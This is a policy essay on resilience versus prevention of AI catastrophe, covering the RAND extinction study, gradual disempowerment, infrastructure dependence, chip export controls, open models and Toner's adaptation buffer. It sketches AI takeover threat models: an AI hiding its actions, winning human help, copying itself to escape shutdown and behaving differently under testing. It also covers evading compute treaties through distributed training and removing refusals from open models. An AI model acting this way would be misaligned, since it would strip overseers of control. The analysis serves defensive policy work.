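Buterin's argument requires at least one trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable as the leading one. Suppose five companies have comparable systems, each with a 20% chance of being trustworthy. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is trustworthy is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

But Demski points out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If all five succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 20%. More systems add little protection if they share a weakness, as with suppliers that use the same software. Finnveden expects that several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

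How far defenders can safely fall behind depends on how fast AI progresses. Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by longer than that. Davidson considers six months manageable, because both a takeover and the rollout of physical defences would take years.

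Their disagreement depends partly on how fast AI improves. In his response, Buterin noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an AI with a six-month lead can do tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals can. If AI systems sped up their own development so much that the doubling took one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. A defender with weaker AI might cope in the first case, but it is hard to see how it could in the second.

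Some defences avoid these problems because they need no advanced AI. An air filter that a school installed in 2026 will still clean the air in 2030, whoever has the most capable AI by then. Resilience is therefore most useful against a hostile AI when it consists of simple equipment that people install beforehand. It is much less likely to work if a trustworthy AI has to invent the defences during the crisis.

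Neither side treats such defences as a replacement for prevention. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in 10 years than in 3, and favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware to delay it. Kokotajlo wants international regulation. He compares the problem to murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the most important thing is for the most powerful AI systems to be trustworthy at all times.

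### Could a hostile AI kill everyone?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try to. Their starting hypothesis, Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for such a scenario in three areas: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change.

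They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out for it to kill everyone. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, though either would be extremely hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

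The team also identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. The examples in the right-hand column are not from the study.

| What the AI would need | Measures that could deny it |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Alignment research and testing before release |
| Control of the key physical systems | Separate networks and manual controls |
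| The ability to win human help and hide its actions | Monitoring, whistleblower protection and incident reports |
| The ability to keep operating without people | Human staff in essential supply chains |

The first row is prevention and the others are largely resilience. The study therefore somewhat supports defence in depth, but it offers less reason for optimism, because Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

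Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI with permanent control of the world would not need to cause extinction quickly. Isolated survivors would make a quick extinction difficult but offer little protection over thousands of years. This is a good objection to using the RAND study as evidence that people would win. Resilience has to keep people able to regain control, which is much harder than keeping some of them alive. The study also leaves out permanent disempowerment because it focuses on extinction.

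Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that this makes sense only for people who care little about AI's benefits. That claim is too strong, because someone could value the benefits highly and still want a halt if they think the danger is large. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on chemicals that heat the planet, and better surveillance for pandemics. All of these would be useful even if AI posed no threat.

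### Limits that even a superintelligence would face

Gruetzemacher's idea of relying on physical and mathematical limits comes from other RAND research, including a study of these limits by Geist and Moon. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on this earlier work and look for limits that engineers could use. They draw on computational complexity (some problems take impractically long to solve), information theory, and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

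They illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. They add stronger protections as they assume AIvan is more capable, ending with a one-time pad. Alice shifts each letter by its own random number, using a list that only she and Bob have and that they never use again. If AIvan intercepts four letters, the message could be STOP, WAIT or any other four letters, because each of these would produce the same code under some list of numbers. More intelligence wouldn't help AIvan, because the code contains no information about which message is right.

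This limit is real, but it protects only a message, and only while the list stays secret. An AI may find it easier to influence people than to defeat the mathematics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest requiring several people to authorise an important action. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any given official. If an action needs approval from three of five officials, and persuading one doesn't make the others easier to persuade, the AI's chance of success falls to about 0.9%. The protection would be weaker if the officials read the same reports and trusted the same adviser.

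The two researchers call their central claim a hypothesis that still needs testing. They hope to make an attack take enough time and resources that people can detect it and respond, though they don't expect perfect containment.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that physical limits exist but think they are too far above human ability to be much comfort. A page on their book's website, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage. However, some limits are much closer to human ability. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until nobody, however intelligent, can predict what happens next. A superintelligence could have trouble planning far ahead in some situations,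 though it might adapt faster than people when its plan went wrong.

A limit is useful only if engineers can build a safeguard around it and people notice the attack in time. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Models may also behave differently during testing than in use. Better detection would help both prevention and resilience.

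### When institutions no longer need people

Detection is even harder when people lose control slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, argues that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a major reason to look after human interests.

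Each step could seem sensible. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry uses AI because it drafts better rules. The changes then reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that taxes those companies depends less on the incomes of ordinary citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers often have less reason to answer to taxpayers.

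People could lose bargaining power if AI takes over most of their work. A general strike can stop most of an economy when people do 80% of the work, but if they do only 5%, the government can wait for the strikers to run out of money. People would still have the right to vote, but they would have fewer ways to pressure a government that ignored the result.

The argument is a warning about incentives, but it doesn't establish that people will lose control permanently. In many countries, children and retired people have little economic power, yet governments spend heavily on them because relatives care about them and laws protect them. But those protections depend on people who do have power, and might not last if nearly everyone became dependent.

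Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions to AI doesn't by itself cause a catastrophe. People can still reverse the arrangement if they keep the right to decide and have a replacement for the AI and institutions that can make the change. Resilience should therefore be judged by whether it keeps the arrangement reversible.

### AI in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is one area where reliance on AI could become impossible to reverse. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, draws on a year of research. It describes how AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, while AI itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure in either could therefore spread to the other. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to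 step in or reverse course.

Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study recommends managing AI's risks now, using methods already established for new technology, before changes become too difficult or expensive. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky more specifically advises mapping the systems that AI relies on, hardening them, and testing whether the failure of one component would bring down the rest.

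Larry Clinton of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that five reviews of different sectors all found AI adoption moving faster than governance, even at the most capable organisations. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends limiting what AI may do without human involvement, because cascading failures can go beyond anything in its training. Utility Dive reports that guidance from the United States and six allied countries also covers fail-safes for infrastructure that uses AI.

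American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority, since a data centre failure could disrupt vital government functions. Backup power and spare data centres would protect hospitals that rely on AI, but they could also make a dangerous AI harder to switch off, a problem manual fallbacks don't have.

Air travel shows how dependence on AI can start small. The US aviation regulator is extending an AI system that advises on congestion to all 22 air traffic control centres, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). In its first weeks over Washington, the system helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes on each. Losing the system tomorrow would hardly matter, but it could matter a lot once airlines had planned busier schedules around it.

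Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, describes an economic model of this problem by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises total output by less than 1%. Making the same tasks one-tenth as productive cuts output by 68% at first, because other work depends on them. A standard formula for closely linked tasks gives about the same results. If *a* is the productivity of the affected tasks compared with normal, output compared with normal is

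(0.99 + 0.01 × *a*⁻⁴)^(−1/4).

| Productivity of the affected tasks | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Ten times normal | +0.3% |
| Half of normal | −3% |
| One-tenth of normal | −68% |

In the middle row, if people could fall back on doing the work by hand at half the usual speed, the economy would lose 3% instead of 68%. These figures depend on how closely linked the tasks are. Replacing both −4 and −1/4 in the formula with −1 reduces the largest loss to 8%.

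A fallback can be worth keeping even if it doesn't work as well as the automated system. When a system that calculates aircraft weight and balance failed at Delta in November 2026, crews used manual workarounds. The failure still delayed more than 1,000 flights, according to Neely.

### Measured losses of skill

The skills that manual fallbacks rely on may fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

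The decline is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study of 1,443 patients was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

AI can also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. A short quiz is a limited measure, but the result matters because today's trainees would later have to operate the fallbacks.

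A country could run short of skilled workers even if its current workers kept their skills. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career paths could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. Suppose a power company has 1,000 engineers who can run its grid by hand, 4% of them leave each year, and it trains no replacements. It would have about 665 left after 10 years and about 440 after 20. If the automation then performs worse than expected or fails, rebuilding the workforce could take years. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers as insurance.

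### Would human fallbacks stop disempowerment or only delay it?

Reserves, practice and manual controls would reduce the damage from a sudden AI failure and make it easier to withdraw a system that people distrust. But they preserve only the ability to manage without AI, and don't give institutions a reason to use that ability or to serve people while AI is still in use. For example, plenty of people play excellent chess, but nobody needs them to find the best move, so their skill gives them no bargaining power.

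Competition would also push companies to drop their fallbacks. Suppose a bank has a profit margin of 5% and spends 3% of its revenue on staff who could run it without AI. A rival that dismissed such staff would have a margin of 8%, at least until its first serious failure. A law could require every bank to keep these staff, but it would last only while the government still answered to people who wanted it. Banks would have a reason to lobby against the law, and foreign competitors might not have to follow it.

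Human skills and fallbacks alone would therefore probably delay gradual disempowerment but not stop it. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to secure their influence in other ways, such as having people make the final decisions in courts and ministries, or spreading ownership of AI widely enough that citizens didn't depend on wages alone. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these steps would be easier to take early, while governments and companies still needed human cooperation.

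Regular drills could help people notice how much influence they were losing. A regulator could require each power company to run part of its network without AI once a year and publish how long it managed. If the typical time fell from 30 days to 3, legislators would have a specific warning to act on while engineers could still fix the problem.

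## Whether decentralisation weakens the means of prevention

Engineers who can run a power grid by hand make a society more resilient without hindering efforts to prevent a dangerous AI, but decentralising the AI industry would make prevention harder. Only a few companies can produce the machines, chips and memory that advanced AI needs. A fire, an earthquake or a war could therefore stop the supply, but officials who want to stop a dangerous project also need the cooperation of only a few firms. An independent second supplier would make the supply chain less fragile and reduce officials' control over AI.

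### From lithography machines to the cloud

The chain begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. They cost about $380 million each and depend on optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*. If ASML stopped production, chip factories could keep using their existing machines as long as engineers could still service them, so the damage would build up over years. Blocking exports takes just as long to have an effect, but the effect lasts. US controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and the research group Epoch AI expects TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area as its Chinese rival SMIC until at least 2030.

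TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had a record 72.5% of the market for making other firms' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC at 5.4%. A long stoppage at TSMC would end most deliveries of new AI chips, including those Nvidia designs, but data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. Governments can restrict whose designs a manufacturer may make.

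An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that SK hynix had 50% of this market in the second quarter and Samsung 33%. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung may have moved ahead since, but both companies are South Korean, so firms in one country still supply five-sixths of the market. Without this memory, manufacturers could not finish most AI chips, however many processors TSMC made. A government that blocks memory exports to one buyer has the same effect on that buyer.

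Data centres have many owners, but about half of their capacity is in the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts there by the end of 2026, over 24 in China and about 31 elsewhere. If one site fails, its customers lose service until the operator can move their work. A government can cut off a site's electricity or send inspectors, and large sites are hard to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Chinese site by counting the cooling units in satellite images.

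Most organisations reach these computers through cloud companies. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft take about 70–80% of cloud revenue in the UK, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. A failure at either company could interrupt hospitals, banks and public services at once. A government could also require both companies to check who is renting large amounts of computing power, and to cut off a dangerous customer. The United States is better placed to do this than the UK, because both companies are American.

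A failure at ASML would take years to hurt most people, one at TSMC would take months, and one at a cloud company takes minutes. Dependence is therefore most dangerous to daily life at the end of the supply chain, while control over who can build advanced AI in future comes mostly from the start. A second cloud provider helps a hospital a lot, and it weakens prevention only a little if both providers follow the same rules. A second maker of extreme ultraviolet machines outside those rules would do little for the hospital but would greatly help anyone trying to avoid the controls. In an emergency, however, prevention also needs the end of the chain, because only data centres and cloud companies can quickly stop an AI system already running on their computers.

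### Governing AI through computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues set out how governments could use the concentrated supply chain for AI chips. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can easily copy data and algorithms, but computing power comes from physical chips, which can be counted and withheld from particular buyers. Large collections of chips can also be detected. Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties, together with the concentrated supply chain, make computing power useful for governing AI. They proposed using it to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets the means to do so, and to enforce rules. But they warned that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

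The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

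The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, but companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their purchases. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The department also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that officials had never enforced. American policy therefore targets particular countries and is much narrower than the general oversight that a halt to AI development would need.

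Congress may restrict chip sales further. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The government currently allows sales of the older H200 chip case by case. China objected to the bills in July on grounds of resilience (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

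Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. Its strictest option would have chips send signals that reveal their location. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirements. If Foster is right, inspectors could track chips long after their sale without making anyone's supply less reliable.

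### Do the controls hold, or create a second supply chain?

So far the controls have limited how much computing power China can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output in the same year equals about 23 million H100s. Even this output from Huawei depends on foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

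Cottier and Bye estimate, for example, that the working chips at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That probably makes the site one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

That is a large gap in a race, but it doesn't mean China lacks the computing power to build dangerous AI. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one model at 40% of their full speed, they would reach the limit in

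10²⁴ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 31,000 seconds,

or less than nine hours. Export controls can therefore keep China behind the United States, but they can't enforce a halt like the one in the draft. That would need China's agreement and inspectors inside its data centres.

A second supply chain is forming. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this does not yet make DeepSeek independent of other chip suppliers. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. In their account, DeepSeek gets computing power it can't buy elsewhere, and Huawei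 gets a leading AI developer to make its chips useful.

The controls seem to have sped this up. Without them, Chinese companies would probably have bought far more American chips and had less reason to help Huawei improve its own. ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces the Chinese industry's concern about foreign chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. But the controls didn't start the shift, because China had been aiming for technological self-sufficiency since 2006, as the World Economic Forum notes.

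Both effects are real. The shortage is already severe, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines to be ready until after 2030. Chip controls therefore work better for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

Selling more chips would keep China dependent, but would also give it the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sim and colleagues advise governments that control a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent and not use it routinely, because each use gives others a reason to find another supplier. That advice is sensible for trade disputes, but a government that thinks dangerous AI is two years away may have no reason to wait.

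### A war over Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, partly because so many industries need Taiwanese chips. Factories elsewhere would reduce the loss, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them, but progress is slow. According to the World Economic Forum, TSMC's factories in Arizona, on which the United States is spending nearly $12 billion, will still make chips a generation behind Taiwan's once they are all running. Those chips are good enough for most ordinary uses, but less so for the most advanced AI.

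Factories in friendly countries could also preserve the chip controls. Suppose factories outside Taiwan could make 10% of Nvidia's chips (an invented figure). If a war stopped production in Taiwan, Nvidia's annual output would fall from 23 million H100 equivalents to 2.3 million. If Huawei kept making its 880,000, its share of the two companies' total would rise from 4% to 28%. If factories outside Taiwan could make half of Nvidia's chips, Huawei's share would rise only to 7%.

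Chip factories outside Taiwan could make a war over the island more likely. In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", because China would suffer from losing it and the United States had a strong interest in protecting it. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, went further and proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. If both powers could get enough chips elsewhere, China would lose less by invading and the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan.

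Nobody can test this theory directly, and the historical evidence is mixed. China and Taiwan fought over small islands in the 1950s, long before TSMC opened in 1987, but China didn't invade Taiwan itself, so something other than chips has helped to prevent an invasion. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was a major customer for its gas, so economic ties don't reliably prevent wars. Export controls may already have weakened this deterrent, because a country that can't buy TSMC's best AI chips has less to lose if the factories are destroyed.

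There is stronger evidence for the economic benefit of new factories than for the danger to peace, but a small increase in the chance of war could cancel that benefit. If the chance of war is 10% and the factories would reduce its cost from $10 trillion to $8 trillion, the expected cost falls from $1 trillion to $0.8 trillion. But if the weaker shield raised the chance of war to 12.5%, the expected cost would return to $1 trillion. This calculation leaves out the deaths and the risk that the war becomes nuclear.

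Building chip factories outside Taiwan doesn't necessarily weaken control over AI. American officials can inspect a TSMC factory in Arizona more easily than one in Taiwan, and the Arizona factory still needs ASML's lithography machines. Taiwan would lose influence, but the United States and its allies would keep theirs. Control over AI would weaken much more if China could make its own lithography machines, even if no factory moved.

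### Open models and distributed computing

When a company runs an AI model only on its own servers, its customers lose the model if the company goes bankrupt, has an outage or decides to cut them off. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a hospital could keep a copy on its own computers and use it even when the internet is down. Sim and colleagues list this reliable access among the advantages of open models for a small country such as Singapore, since nobody can withdraw access after release.

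For prevention, the same property is a serious drawback. If a company discovers that its hosted model can help make a biological weapon, it can switch the model off or add a filter that afternoon. If the model is open, it can only ask people to delete their copies. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a copy, and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that they all do is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

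An attacker needs only one surviving copy of a model, as does a hospital that relies on it. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour openness, concede that openness might make a superintelligence harder to control.

How much control is lost by releasing a model depends on what the model can do. The loss is very small if it can only summarise medical records, but large if it can plan a cyberattack. Open models also help defenders test their own systems, but fixing a flaw can take longer than exploiting it.

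Distributed computing raises a similar problem for inspectors. Developers usually train large models in a few big data centres because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Training across many smaller sites would survive a power cut or an attack on any one of them, but it would be harder to find. It would also weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because rivals could no longer disable a project by sabotaging one building.

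The draft treaty illustrates the difficulty. It lets people keep up to 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities. Suppose 1,000 owners of 16 chips each secretly linked them over the internet, and the slow connections limited the chips to 20% of their full speed. Together they would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ≈ 310,000 seconds,

or less than four days. They would need about $500 million worth of chips and a thousand people who could keep a secret, so this is not an easy way to cheat. But a government could supply both, and better methods for training over slow connections would help it.

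Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more people could do it. Operators can shut down a dangerous AI system that runs in a single data centre, at least until it copies itself elsewhere. If people were already running copies on thousands of private computers, engineers might have to disconnect whole networks to stop it, as in the shutdowns that Gruetzemacher considers.

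### Who controls the chokepoint

When fewer companies build advanced AI, it is easier to stop a dangerous project, but also easier for one group to seize power. If a government allows only one company to build the most advanced AI, inspectors have a single project to watch. But the company's leaders, or officials who take it over, could use its AI to replace the soldiers and civil servants who might otherwise refuse their orders. Opponents would have no comparable AI, and the government could stop them from buying the chips to build one.

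Existing controls are far milder, but they already give officials wide discretion. The November 2026 rule took effect without the usual prior public consultation, according to CyberScoop. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion. A future administration could use the same powers to win unrelated concessions from other countries, or to reward loyal companies at home.

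Decentralisation protects against this danger, because no single ruler can cut everyone else off if several countries can make advanced chips and many organisations have capable models. But it may also make it impossible to cut off a terrorist group or a careless company. Both fears are reasonable, and someone who mainly fears dictatorship will accept more of this risk than someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics.

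Dividing control over a means of prevention can preserve it while making it harder to abuse. In Buterin's proposal, AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off an opponent's chips and keep their own running. But someone could still threaten to stop all the chips at once, and a mistake could stop them all.

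The number of signatures matters too. Suppose each body has a 1% chance each year of wrongly refusing to sign, because of an error, a hack or political pressure. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger and refusing. If their decisions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule for keeping the chips running | Chance of a wrongful stop each year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
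|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 3% | 99% |
| Any two must sign | 0.03% | 90% |

Requiring signatures from two of the three bodies instead of one makes wrongful stops about a hundred times rarer, but the bodies then miss one emergency in ten instead of one in 125. The better rule depends on how much damage a wrongful stop would do. If hospitals and power grids could manage for a week without AI, a country could accept more wrongful stops and require only one signature. The figures would be less reliable if all three bodies depended on the same intelligence agency.

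### Measures with and without a cost to prevention

Decentralising a supply chain weakens prevention only if the chain supplies things that help people build or run dangerous AI. Governments can therefore store grain and insulin in as many places as they like. Spreading out the supply of chips, model weights and computing power could weaken prevention, depending on whether new suppliers follow the same rules as the old ones.

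| Measure | What people depend on less | Cost to prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Food stocks and more varied suppliers | Imports and a few exporters | None |
| Spare transformers, islanding and local power | The wider grid | None, unless data centres use them to resist a shutdown |
| Stocks of medicine and spare factories | A few manufacturers | None for ordinary medicines |
| Manual controls | AI and cloud companies | None, and they make shutdowns easier |
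| A second cloud provider under the same rules | One cloud company | Small |
| Chip factories in allied countries | Taiwan | Small while they need ASML's machines, apart from the possible effect on a war |
| Lithography machines from outside the controls | ASML and its allies | Large |
| Open release of the most capable models | A few AI companies | Large, because nobody can recall them |
| Large-scale training across many small sites | Big data centres | Large, because inspectors may not find it |

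Buterin's idea of making vaccines in any modern medical facility might put equipment for making DNA in thousands more buildings. Unless each machine screened for dangerous sequences, the measure would improve resilience but weaken prevention.

A country can get some of the resilience of decentralised AI without releasing the most capable models. A hospital could keep a small, older open model for outages. It would perform worse than the best hosted models, but it would work without the cloud, and attackers can already download it.

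## Whether resilience can be built in time

A hospital can keep open models for outages, but attackers can download the same models, so the hospital's defences need to be ready before open models are capable enough to help attack it. When a company first builds an AI that can find flaws in power-station software, it can choose who uses it and cut off anyone who abuses it. Some months later, an open model can do the same work, and nobody can cut off its users. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to strengthen their defences.

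### The adaptation buffer

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely, because the cost of matching a given model falls so fast. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The computing needed to train it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

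Officials can watch the few data centres that train the most advanced models. But an AI that helps a novice make smallpox gets cheaper to train without becoming less dangerous, so officials would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

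In Toner's account, the buffer is the time between when experts can clearly see a capability coming and when it is widely available. Governments can therefore start it earlier by improving forecasts, or end it later by delaying open release. Kapoor and Narayanan object that controls on release gain a few months at most, but Toner sees gaining those months as the reason to have the controls.

The two ends matter for different defences. Suppose experts foresee a capability *F* months before the first model has it, and an open model follows *G* months after that. A defence that takes *D* months is ready in time if

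*D* ≤ *F* + *G*.

If *G* is 6 months, a four-month repair needs no forecast, but a 24-month repair needs a correct forecast 18 months ahead and a government that acts on it immediately.

Toner limits her argument to misuse. Terrorists have to wait for a capability to spread, but an AI that turned against its developer would have it from the first day, so *G* would be zero. She also points out that societies have long experience with people who have new weapons, but none with machines more capable than humans. Even for misuse, she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

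The buffer can also end early. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Toner writes that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and sort responses by the stage of harm they address. Avoidance makes dangerous use of the AI less likely, defence makes such use less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the wider damage if it does.

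In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) to employees of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details hard to find, and the government can deter others by punishing offenders. If the emails arrive anyway, training and warning software make employees less likely to fall for them. The company can also limit sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

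If the criminal still steals the plans for a weapon and sells them to a hostile state, the damage depends on whether that state can use them. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones. Plans tend to leave out things that experienced engineers know, so the government could also give those engineers reasons not to work for that state.

A company could probably do most of this within a few months, but protecting a power grid takes longer. For a grid, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements against cyberterrorism (avoidance), AI that finds and repairs flaws (defence), and backup power and restart drills (remedy). Treaties and spare equipment can take years.

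Past adaptation has often been slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths rose with the number of cars until about 1970. They then fell even though traffic kept growing, thanks to measures such as seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Societies had time to learn because each crash killed only a few people, but an engineered pandemic would give them less time.

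### How long the buffer is in late 2026

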